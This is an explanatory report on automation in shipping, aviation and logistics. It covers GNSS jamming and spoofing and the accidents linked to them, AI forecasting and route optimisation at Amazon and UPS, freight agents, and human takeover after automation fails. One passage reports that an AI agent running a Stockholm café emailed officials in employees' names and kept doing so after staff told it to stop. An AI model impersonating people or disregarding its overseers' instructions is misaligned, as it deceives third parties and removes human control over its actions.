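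In 2022 the Korean company Avikus tested its HiNAS 2.0 system on the gas carrier *Prism Courage*, which sailed about 20,000 kilometres from the Gulf of Mexico to South Korea. The software chose the course and speed and steered for roughly half of the voyage, and a crew supervised throughout. Avikus reported that the system avoided other ships about 100 times and cut fuel use by around 7%. The company has since sold versions of the system to other shipowners.

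Better collision avoidance would be welcome. Britain's marine accident investigators said in July 2025 that serious collisions between merchant ships showed no sign of becoming rarer, according to Marine Link's *Marine Accident Investigation News* (2026). Robosys, which sells a rival system called VOYAGER AI, advertises fully autonomous navigation and manoeuvres that follow the international collision rules, but a list of functions doesn't show how reliably they work.

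Even 100 successful manoeuvres are weak evidence of safety. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a system that has not failed in 100 independent attempts could still fail up to about 3% of the time. A merchant ship can meet 100 other vessels in a few days near a busy coast. The tests also took place with officers ready to intervene. As with Hawk and Falcon, counting near misses is not enough. Experienced captains should also judge the manoeuvres, because the collision rules require early and substantial action. Governments have been working on an international code for autonomous ships, but it can't replace such tests.

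### One signal feeds many instruments

Ships and aircraft get their position from the signals of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), most often the US Global Positioning System (GPS). On a ship, the receiver sends the position to the electronic chart that officers navigate by and to the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 2026).

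The two main forms of interference are jamming, which blocks satellite signals so the receiver loses its position, and spoofing, which supplies false signals so the receiver calculates a wrong position.

Bad satellite data can affect a ship's chart, AIS, radar and autopilot at the same time, according to GeoGarage (2026), a marine charting blog. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) notes that onboard clocks may rely on GPS too. This is a common-cause failure. An officer who compares the chart with the ship's AIS position may take a match as confirmation, even though both positions come from the same bad data.

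AIS then spreads the error to other ships. An experienced crew might get one ship through the Strait of Hormuz by eye, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), but this is much harder when many ships are broadcasting false positions. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory described the result as "just chaos on your electronic chart display".

Position errors can also affect planning software on shore. A port that predicts arrivals from AIS could assign berths using positions that are wrong by many miles, even if its prediction model is working correctly.

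### How common is interference?

Raymaker and colleagues made the first global measurement of large-scale spoofing at sea. They collected AIS records from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They then looked for impossible readings, including speeds above 60 knots, positions on land and positions more than 5 kilometres from where a ship's earlier movement would have taken it. They counted an episode if at least 70% of a ship's reported points over half an hour failed one of these tests. A faulty transmitter could produce the same pattern on one ship, so they also looked for places where many ships' tracks went wrong together.

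They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes. Some may have come from faulty equipment or from crews who falsified their own positions. But the shared errors pointed to 31 problem areas, including parts of the Black Sea, the Baltic and the Strait of Hormuz. At least 22 of these areas showed strong evidence of spoofing.

The method seems reliable. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, it typically flagged fewer than one vessel in a thousand, and independent reports of spoofing matched 13 of the 31 areas. The totals are probably too low, because the method leaves out small or brief disturbances.

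The worst interference has been around the Persian Gulf. Over four days in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted an average of 972 affected ships a day. Interference hit 655 cargo ships in the first three days after war broke out with Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*. In November, jamming was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near the strait, according to Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

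Counts of "events" are much less useful than counts of ships. Lloyd's List recorded 1,735 events in those three days, or fewer than three per ship, and they typically lasted three to four hours. Windward (2026) counted 959,627 events in the Gulf in the first quarter, on just over 1,100 ships, or about 870 per ship. The longer period can explain only part of the difference, so the two companies must define "event" differently.

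Interference also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January when it involved seven ships approaching Long Beach. In the same month, Iceland and 13 other European countries warned the shipping industry about the danger (Iceland's Ministry of Infrastructure, *Letter to International Maritime Community on the safety and security risks*, 2026).

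Pilots are also reporting more satellite navigation interference. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, received 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and nearly three times as many reports of spoofing. The FAA put the worldwide average at 900 spoofing reports a day in June 2025, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S.* Some of the increase may be because pilots have become more willing to report interference. Interference can cause navigation warnings, unexpected changes of route and false or missing terrain alerts, but EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable.

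Most flights cope with GPS jamming because they have other ways to navigate. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, and climb again. The pilots then approached from another direction and landed on time.

### Accidents linked to interference

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. Outside analysts blame spoofing, but the shipping line has not confirmed it, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false tracks at the same place in January, months before the grounding, which supports the analysts' explanation. GeoGarage also links a June 2025 collision between the tankers *Adalynn* and *Front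 Eagle* to interference.

Official investigators have published more about an aircraft accident. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance hit a mountain ridge in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. All four people on board died. AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* reports the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Just after midnight, a controller told the pilots they were 1,000 feet too high. They replied that they had lost GPS, and the controller gave them a heading to fly. The crews of three other aircraft reported the same problem, and one needed extra help to find a radio beacon on the ground. At 12:05 a supervisor asked the military to stop jamming GPS, and normal position data returned two minutes later. At 12:08 the pilots said they could see their destination and could continue by sight. The night was moonless,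 and mountains stood between them and the airport. At 12:10 controllers told the military that jamming could resume, and five minutes later the aircraft hit the ridge.

The NTSB has not determined the cause of the crash. The jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, according to the US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026). Pilots had received a warning, Funk noted in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). But the crew's briefing gave the affected area as coordinates and a radius, and they had less than an hour to prepare.

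The crew knew that GPS had failed, so its loss alone seems unlikely to explain why they turned towards the mountains. But the loss created more work at a bad time. The controller had other aircraft to help, and the pilot had to deal with a rapid series of messages about the jamming, according to the Office of Rep. Vasquez's *Rep. Vasquez Demands DOT and DOD Briefing Following Preliminary Report*.

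### A blank display and a false one

A ferry accident in Sweden, which involved neither interference nor AI, shows why a false position can be harder to notice than a missing one. At 02:00 on 22 October 2023, a date fault stopped the GPS receiver in use on the *Marco Polo*, which was carrying 75 people. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), several alarms sounded, and the crew acknowledged them but took no further action.

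One radar now showed an empty box in place of the ship's position. The electronic chart switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using compass heading, speed and past drift. It still showed the ferry on its planned route, and only small markings at the side of the screen indicated that the position was an estimate.

A seaman noticed the empty box and told the officer on watch. The officer saw nothing wrong on the instruments he was monitoring and concluded that the problem was limited to that radar.

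According to the chart's estimate, the ferry was drifting two degrees to the right of its heading, but it was actually drifting two or three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, an error of four or five degrees adds up to two to three nautical miles in two hours, which was enough to put the ferry on the wrong side of an island.

The ferry struck a shoal at 05:13. The captain came to the bridge, checked the chart, which still showed the ship on course, and continued. Eleven minutes later, the ferry ran aground again and got stuck. The captain thought it had lost propulsion and was drifting. When he called the rescue centre an hour later, the operator saw from AIS that the ferry appeared to be on a shoal. The captain replied that he was in 30 metres of water. He realised his mistake only after a second call, at 06:49, when the operator asked him to check the position on a paper chart.

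By then the crew had felt two groundings, received reports of water in the tanks and seen oil around the ship. They found another explanation for each because the chart looked normal. Yet the radar with the empty box was still receiving echoes from the land on both sides, and the echo sounder, which measures depth, could have warned of shallow water if anyone had switched it on. The investigators blamed the crew's reliance on a single method and poor procedures for navigating without GPS.

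Spoofing could have made the error even harder to find. The receiver would have appeared to be working, so there might have been no alarm and no markings on the chart. The AIS position that alerted the rescue operator would probably also have been false.

### What a crew can check

BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), written for ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, tells crews to plan for satellite positions to be unavailable or unreliable throughout the passage. They should measure the distance and direction of known landmarks by radar and plot the result on the chart. They should also keep the echo sounder on, watch for landmarks and maintain dead reckoning from the compass and speed log.

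All of these checks have limits. Radar needs a recognisable object within range, and a depth reading helps only where the seabed has a distinctive shape. Dead reckoning can expose a sudden jump of several miles, but its own errors grow with time, as happened on the *Marco Polo*. Used together near a coast, these checks should reveal most position errors large enough to endanger a ship.

A single observation made independently of GPS can be enough to reveal a GPS error. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes an Australian case in which the pilot and bridge team were relying only on GPS when the pilot noticed that a navigation light was showing red, which warns of danger. The ship was within 200 metres of a reef that it would normally have passed at 1,500 metres.

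The same approach works for false ships. INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, describes a vessel that suddenly appeared on AIS and moved realistically, in an apparent attempt to force a tanker into Iranian waters. The tanker's crew found no radar echo and saw nothing through binoculars. Collision-avoidance software could also check AIS against radar and cameras, provided that its developers don't let an AIS report outweigh a missing radar echo.

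Checking takes time, and interference adds to the workload and stress of crews that may already be small, as The Navigator's *WAYPOINT* (2026) notes. Checking also takes practice. BIMCO recommends at least one drill before entering the strait, and Harding reports that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation.

Better equipment would reduce the burden. BIMCO suggests antennas that resist jamming and spoofing, and newer receivers could help the many ships that still use only the original civilian GPS signal. The British government wants the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, to approve eLoran as another source of position data for ships' navigation systems, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF, a group that campaigns for alternatives to GPS. eLoran uses powerful radio transmitters on land, so interference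 with satellite signals would not affect it, but only ships within range that carry an eLoran receiver could use it.

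## What does AI do in warehouses and deliveries?

Software makes decisions about every online order, starting before the customer places it. Machine-learning systems mostly forecast demand and arrival times, optimisation software plans routes, and fixed rules still make many of the other decisions. Retailers and freight companies report large savings from all three, but outsiders have checked very few of the figures.

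### Stocking a lamp before anyone orders it

Amazon uses machine learning models to forecast demand for more than 400 million products a day, as part of a group of systems called Supply Chain Optimization Technology (SCOT). According to Amazon, older models relied on sales history, while the one announced in 2025 also uses weather patterns and holiday schedules.

In its account of SCOT, Amazon says that machine learning, which it introduced about a decade ago, improved forecasting accuracy 15-fold within two years. That figure is hard to interpret. If it means that errors became 15 times smaller, a forecast that was once 30% off would be only 2% off, which seems implausible for individual products.

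How many lamps a retailer should order depends on both the forecast and the money it stands to make or lose on each lamp. Suppose it earns $10 on each lamp sold and loses $5 on each one left over. Adding another lamp is then worthwhile as long as the chance of selling it is above one in three. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120, the best order is about 107. If a better forecast narrows the range to between 95 and 105, the best order falls to about 102. The retailer then holds about two lamps more than the average demand of 100, instead of seven, which saves money but leaves less to sell if deliveries stop.

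SCOT also decides where to store the stock. Its director told Inside Retail that this affects whether Amazon can deliver the same day, since a lamp stored across the country from the customer can't arrive by evening.

When the order comes in, software has to choose a warehouse. A fixed rule could pick the nearest one with stock. If the customer also wants a bulb that only a more distant warehouse has, following the rule means sending two parcels at $6 each. The distant warehouse has both items and could send them together for $8, a day later. An optimiser can weigh the $4 saving against the delay, and can do so for thousands of orders competing for the same stock.

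### Robots, pickers and vans

In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry whole shelves to workers, who pick out the items. A central program assigns the robots their tasks, and each robot needs a path that avoids the others. One traditional method plans the paths one at a time, fitting each new path around those already planned. This is simple, but the last robot may wait a long time. According to *DeepFleet*, such methods work well with simplified robots but work poorly once the calculations include realistic movement.

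Amazon's engineers wanted machine-learning models that could predict congestion among warehouse robots. They tested their four designs on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of the training data. Each model predicted the robots' movements over the next 60 seconds. The engineers then compared the share of time the robots were predicted to lose by getting in each other's way with the share they actually lost. The best model was off by 3.4% and the worst by 187%. If robots lost 10% of their time, a 3.4% error would mean predicting about 9.7% or 10.3%, and a 187% error would mean predicting almost 29%.

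These tests measured predictions, so they can't confirm Amazon's claim, repeated by its cloud division AWS, that DeepFleet cuts robot travel time by 10%. Comparing similar warehouses with and without the model could confirm it. Even if the claim is right, the customer may not notice. If a robot spends two minutes carrying the lamp's shelf, the saving is 12 seconds. Amazon benefits more, because the same robots can make more trips.

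Announcements also don't reliably show which systems stay in use. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, and Project Eluna, an AI model that advises warehouse operators. Four months later, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay. In June 2026, the company unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational instructions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

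Van loading can rely on much simpler software. At UPS, loaders used to memorise the usual delivery sequences for up to three vans. In 2003 the company began introducing conventional software that looks up each scanned address and prints a label with a van number and shelf position. Holland and colleagues report that by 2011 UPS credited a wider set of planning tools, including this software, with saving 85 million miles of driving a year. UPS later expected ORION, its far more complex route optimiser, to save another 100 million.

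### Finding a good route

A UPS driver typically makes 140 to 160 stops a day. A driver could make 150 stops in about 10²⁶² different sequences. If a billion computers had each checked a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang, they would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ by now.

Exact methods avoid most of this work by proving that whole groups of routes cannot contain the best one. They can solve some very large problems, but UPS found them too slow because it knows the complete list of stops only when the van is full, and the driver leaves immediately afterwards. UPS calculated that one wasted minute per driver per day would cost it $15 million a year.

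A route that always goes to the nearest remaining stop is quick to calculate but can be poor. Suppose a van leaves a depot on a straight road, visits five customers along it and returns to the depot. A is 1 km east of the depot, B is 2 km west, C is 5 km east, D is 10 km west and E is 22 km east.

A van drives from the depot to the nearest stop, A. B is 3 km from A and C is 4 km from A, so the van turns round and goes to B. It keeps going to the closer stop and turning round, and drives 80 km in total.

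A heuristic called local search starts with a complete route like this one and makes small changes. It might cut the route in two places, reverse the stops in between and keep the result if it is shorter. Two such changes are enough here:

| Order of stops | Legs, including the return (km) | Total (km) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (nearest first) | 1 + 3 + 7 + 15 + 32 + 22 | 80 |
| A, C, B, D, E (reverse B and C) | 1 + 4 + 7 + 8 + 32 + 22 | 74 |
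| A, C, E, D, B (reverse B, D and E) | 1 + 4 + 17 + 32 + 8 + 2 | 64 |

No route can be shorter than 64 km, because the van has to reach both ends of a 32 km stretch and come back. Such an easy proof is rarely possible with 150 stops on real streets. Local search can also get stuck on a route that no small change improves, even though a very different route would be better. ORION therefore includes simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a longer route to keep exploring. It also includes a technique that removes a group of stops and puts them back elsewhere in the route.

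Delivery deadlines make the problem harder. If A and B have both paid for early delivery and the van must reach them within its first 5 km, the best order is A, B, D, C, E. That route is 66 km, 2 km longer than the best route without deadlines.

### ORION's first version failed

UPS's first attempt at ORION looked good in the laboratory. Then a team followed its routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them. The routes changed too much from day to day and took no account of where parcels were in the van, so drivers would have had to search for each parcel. Some businesses would have received their deliveries at the end of the day, when they expected a pickup. The maps were also wrong in places.

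The developers had a year to fix this or shut the project down. They spent months building routes by hand to work out what made one good, since UPS had few written rules on the subject. They eventually had ORION minimise a combined cost:

travel + waiting + lateness + departure from the usual order.

The last term was the main innovation. The program can move a customer who is normally between third and tenth on the route to fifteenth, but it adds a penalty for doing so. It also adds penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. In a press report reposted by Low (2015), Jack Levis, who ran the project, said ORION had to know when to "give up a penny to make the results more stable".

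### What did ORION save?

UPS spent $295 million on ORION and estimated that it had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. The company expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year with every US driver using it. FreightWaves' *UPS’ ORION software doesn’t defy the law of physics* reports that ORION cuts an average of 6 to 8 miles per route per day and that each mile saved, across all drivers, is worth $50 million a year, which gives the same total of $300 million to $400 million.

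The figures are consistent with each other, but they all come from UPS. A finance group within the company, separate from the ORION project, checked the savings. This is better than the developers checking their own work, but it is not an outside audit.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the optimiser. Staff spent an average of six days preparing each route, which included correcting maps and training the driver. Delivery centres had to update their work measurements before they could start, and the deployment team stayed until performance had improved for at least two weeks. Some of these steps would probably have saved miles even without ORION. UPS could have separated the effects by giving a few centres the new maps and training but not the optimiser.

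Holland and colleagues, who all worked at UPS, admit that some drivers can beat ORION and that a small percentage of drivers and managers still disliked it. They say a driver might do better because the company's data can be wrong and because people can make judgements that a program can't. For example, drivers had learned to avoid a school when pupils leave, so they had good reason to object to a route that ignored this. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Levis also said that "drivers can do some things that ORION can't do". Other drivers said the program made their work easier or safer because they no longer had to plan a route while driving.

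### Newer maps and moving deadlines

The newer version of ORION can replan a route during the day. Levis told Esri, a mapping company, that UPS was also preparing an optimiser for transport between cities, which would choose the trailer for each parcel and the place to sort it.

Machine learning may help most with the maps, which caused UPS so much trouble. Amazon's Wellspring uses photos and location data from past deliveries to find building entrances and mailrooms. In a US test that began in October 2024, it matched 2.8 million apartment addresses to their buildings and identified parking places for 4 million addresses, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon unveils three AI-based delivery support solutions*. Judging Wellspring's accuracy would also require knowing how often it sent drivers to the wrong door.

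The delivery date a customer sees combines a forecast with a business decision. Suppose a model predicts that a parcel has an 80% chance of arriving within two days and a 95% chance of arriving within three. A shop that promises two days will be late for one customer in five, compared with one in twenty if it promises three, but it may choose the faster promise to win the sale. ORION gives planners a similar choice by letting them set how much spare time to leave before each deadline.

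### Agents that book freight and bargain

Since 2025, logistics companies have been adding agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email, telephone lines and booking systems so that they can take actions as well as write text. How much approval agents need before acting varies widely.

C.H. Robinson (2026), a large US freight broker, reports that it uses hundreds of AI agents, which quote prices in 32 seconds, process orders in 90 seconds and make appointments at 42,000 locations. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere* describes an agent that requests a price from a separate pricing program and passes it on to the customer, so the language model doesn't necessarily decide the price. The agent that handles orders has more discretion, because it helps decide whether goods should share a truck or fill one. Another agent phones carriers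 to check whether they have collected a shipment. Slides that C.H. Robinson (2026) presented in May show exceptions going to human staff.

The company found that shipments whose orders and appointments went through AI reached the market 11% faster on average and had 7% better on-time pickup. It describes these as statistical relationships, which may not be effects of the AI. If AI agents handle the routine shipments and people get the difficult ones, the agents' shipments will do better even if the agents add nothing. The claim about processing speed is easier to believe, since a program can answer an email faster than a busy clerk.

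Customers can now book freight with their own AI agents. In November 2026 the freight company Flexport opened its platform to assistants including Claude and ChatGPT, according to Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026). An agent can book a shipment at the customer's negotiated rate without anyone opening Flexport's website. That rate limits how much the agent can overpay per shipment, but the agent could still book the wrong shipment.

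Negotiating agents also work within limits. Pactum, which sells them, says a buyer sets the goal and limits once, and the agents then negotiate with every supplier on their own. In an early Walmart pilot, a chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, and saved an average of 1.5%, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain's summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article. The talks took 11 days on average and covered supplies such as shopping carts, not goods for sale.

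A 1.5% saving is $15,000 on every million dollars spent, which may be worthwhile with small suppliers that no human buyer would have had time to negotiate with. However, some of the gain comes at the supplier's expense. Pactum reports that Honeywell improved its payment terms by 10% through more than 2,500 such negotiations. If this means Honeywell pays later, its suppliers wait longer for their money.

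### Letting an agent order the stock

The most detailed public trials of agents that order stock have been in small shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran vending machines in the company's offices. It found suppliers and set prices, but it had no access to payments, so a person had to approve every purchase.

Claudius lost money at first. Its results improved after the researchers gave it newer models, showed it what each item had cost and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Adding a second agent as its manager helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Staff could still talk the agents into bad deals, and both agents were ready to sign an onion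 contract that US law forbids, but an employee intervened.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, later put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026). AJC's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, while its budget fell from over $21,000 to under $5,000. Much of that money was spent on setup, so the figures don't show that the agent's orders caused the loss.

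The café's agent emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee. After staff told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The instruction did not prevent further emails, whereas Claudius could not have paid a supplier even if it had ignored its instructions. A company that wants a person to approve large orders should therefore build that limit into the payment system.

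These trials are weak evidence of how often a well-tested agent would fail in a large warehouse. The shops were designed to expose mistakes, customers tried to trick Claudius, and the models in Project Vend date from 2025.

A business can also use a language model to design the ordering method and leave the daily orders to conventional software. *SabreAgent* (2026) tests this on InventoryBench, a set of simulated stock-control problems in which nine of the ten published baseline methods use a language model for every order. SabreAgent uses the model in advance, then produces the orders with statistical forecasts and standard calculations. When the researchers also let the model adjust each order, on a subset of 124 problems, it clearly helped in only one category, which combined real demand data with unpredictable delivery times. Designing the method in advance lets people test it before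 the business spends money on orders. It also prevents many agents from reacting to each other's orders, which can make demand unstable.

### What people can see

UPS drivers can look at their route on a map before they leave, and planners can change some of the settings. But the company keeps the details of ORION's algorithm secret, and the system's designers hid its complexity so that users would not feel intimidated. Staff who don't understand a route can press a key to send the data to the company's specialists, who analyse it and reply. This is a remedy for the opacity, but it depends on specialists being available, and their reply probably comes too late for that day's deliveries.

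A UPS driver's handheld device records the location of every delivery, and the van records its path and where it parks. A manager can compare the driver's route with the one the routing program recommended, but the driver cannot check how the program balanced avoiding a left turn against delivering a parcel on time.

Warehouse workers see even less of the reasoning behind their instructions. A loader at UPS gets a van number and a shelf position, and a picker at Amazon gets a shelf and an item to take from it. Both can do the job without knowing the reasons. A supervisor could trace the lookup that produces the loader's label, but nobody could fully trace a prediction from DeepFleet.

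Many office workers are unsure whether they are dealing with AI. Johnson (2025), a logistics journalist, wrote that most people in the industry sensed they were already using AI agents or dealing with ones they could not see. Customers see a delivery date but not the probabilities behind it or the other warehouses that could have supplied the item.

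## Can people take over when the automation fails?

People can often take over from a failed system, but they may notice the problem late or miss it altogether, especially if the system had been doing most of the work. The supporting experiments are mostly simulations lasting a few hours or days, and there are some important exceptions. The automated aids in them generally followed rules or scripts, so the experiments are weaker evidence about AI. They are also weaker evidence about licensed staff who have relied on a system for years.

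### The job that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who consider operators unreliable will automate as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automation and step in when it fails.

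Taking over from automation requires skill, which deteriorates without use. If a plant's temperature has to rise by ten degrees, an experienced operator makes one or two adjustments and it climbs smoothly. An operator who is out of practice overshoots and overcorrects, so the temperature swings around the target, and then can't tell whether a fault in the plant or the corrections are causing the swings. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

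Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.

Automation is hard to monitor. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

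When a computer makes decisions faster than people can, using more information, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The FAA specialists who review SMART's recommendations are in a similar position. They can see that a new route looks sensible, but they can't redo a forecast based on 200 streams of data.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Operators in 1983 could still use skills they had learned before automation, but the next generation would not have them. Forty years later, staff at the port of Nagoya could load ships from paper worksheets only because some of them remembered how.

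*Ironies of Automation*, a short theoretical paper by Bainbridge, gives some advice that doesn't carry over to transport. If a plant is cheap to shut down, the simplest response to a failure is to shut it down automatically. Planners can do something similar with a ground stop, but controllers can't stop an aircraft already in the air. Bainbridge used an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that people have to stabilise instead.

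### Out of the loop

People who have been supervising a task instead of doing it can be slower or less accurate when they have to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and usually explain it as a loss of situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Even a fully skilled controller can lose situation awareness within minutes.

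Skill fade is the gradual loss of an ability through lack of use. Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it is usually right. A complacent controller may have the skill and knowledge to take over but not check whether they need to.

Skill fade increases dependence even if the software never changes. In the backlog estimate for a port, *D* × (1 − *f*) × *T*, the fraction *f* that people can handle by hand can fall over time. If staff could manage 60% of normal traffic when a system was new but only 40% ten years later, the same outage would leave a backlog 50% larger. Staff can also do the work correctly by hand and still fall far behind, as happened when Britain's flight planning system failed in August 2023.

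### Controllers with an imperfect aid

In two simulations published in 2005, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. Pilots in the simulated airspace had more responsibility for choosing their own routes. In one simulation, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better with it and reported less mental effort. In the other, the aid was sometimes wrong, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. That single result doesn't show that they would have done better overall by working manually.

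An aid can also propose how to separate the two aircraft. *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested one in a simulation at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The aid improved performance at resolving conflicts by 13.7% and cut workload by 46.4%, compared with resolving them manually.

They also tested a display that shows traffic from the side. A radar screen shows aircraft from above and gives their heights as numbers, so the controller has to imagine the vertical picture. The side view reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but when the aid failed for the first time, it offset only 30% of the loss in performance.

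### NASA hides the traffic

In 2015, NASA tested what happens when controllers have no picture of the traffic. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, describes a simulation with eight retired FAA controllers who averaged about 25 years' experience.

Some of the time, the controllers watched a normal radar display, looked for conflicts and pressed a key when they found one. At other times, the display hid every aircraft until the software predicted a conflict. It then showed all the traffic, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted, and the controller had to separate them. Once no conflicts remained, the display hid the traffic again.

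The controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 49% of cases when the traffic had been hidden, and in 59% when they had been watching it. With 20% more aircraft than today, the gap was slightly wider (51% compared with 64%). This looks like good evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem.

A second paper on the same simulation weakens that finding considerably. The first figures combined 20-minute and hour-long runs. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, looked only at the hour-long runs and found almost no gap, 51% against 53%. The average response was faster with hidden traffic, at 45 seconds compared with 68, but with only eight controllers the difference was not statistically significant.

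The controllers also found the work easier when the traffic was hidden. Their answers to questions about the traffic were roughly as accurate as when they had been watching it, but took about a second longer. The researchers suggest that an hour of watching may have tired the controllers enough to cancel out the benefit of knowing the traffic.

Speed is also a poor measure of how well a controller solves a conflict. Controllers who had been watching the traffic sometimes waited on purpose to fit the instruction into a larger plan. Those who had just seen the traffic appear tended to fix the conflict at once. The display encouraged this. When a turn resolved a conflict, the aircraft disappeared from view, and the controller had to switch the display back on to see when to end the turn. A few participants found this cumbersome, which may have led them to choose simple altitude changes.

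Aircraft labels often overlapped when the hidden traffic reappeared, which could also have slowed controllers' responses to it. Controllers who found conflicts themselves may have pressed the key late, which could have made their responses look faster than they were.

The simulation therefore shows that very experienced controllers, starting from nothing, can understand the traffic well enough in under a minute to fix one conflict. But they had working software to show them when and where to look. If that software failed, they would first have to notice the conflict themselves.

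### Two aids and one failure

A larger experiment at the University of Western Australia studied how well people notice automation failures. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants one or both of two aids in an air traffic simulation. A highlighter marked conflicts and near misses for participants to deal with, and a resolver separated the aircraft automatically. The automation failed only once for each participant.

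The table compares how often people missed that failure with how often they missed it when they had only the resolver.

| Aids available | What failed | Change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | (baseline) |
| Both | Resolver only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighter | Highlighter | 42 points higher |

A working highlighter helped people catch the resolver's mistake 23.6 seconds sooner. When the highlighter also failed, people did worse than they did without one. The researchers think participants relied on the coloured aircraft to decide where to look and paid too little attention to the other aircraft.

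Whether to provide both aids therefore depends on how often they fail together. Let *p* be the share of resolver failures in which the highlighter also fails. Adding the highlighter lowers the average miss rate if

8 × (1 − *p*) > 15 × *p*,

which means *p* must be below about 35%. Two independent programs would probably meet that condition easily. Two programs that use the same flight data might not, because one bad position or height could mislead both. That would be a common-cause failure.

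A delay of 23.6 seconds can use up half the time a controller has to notice a problem. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, and the automation has failed to separate them. They are 40 nautical miles apart and will break the five-mile minimum in 131 seconds. Climbing 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute takes 40 of those seconds. If the controller needs another 45 to choose and give an instruction, as in NASA's hour-long runs with hidden traffic, 46 seconds are left to notice the problem.

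This is a deliberately hard case. Most conflicts develop more slowly, and separate alarms in the control room and the aircraft give a last warning.

### Does more automation mean a worse failure?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve routine work but make failures worse. This trade-off is known as the lumberjack effect, and Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares it to felling a tree.

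"More automation" can mean that a system has more authority or that it extends to later stages of a task, which run from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives a ten-point scale for authority, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. A system that suggests a single option is at level 4.

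The main evidence for the trade-off is a meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled the results of 18 experiments that each compared different amounts of automation. They describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after the automation failed.

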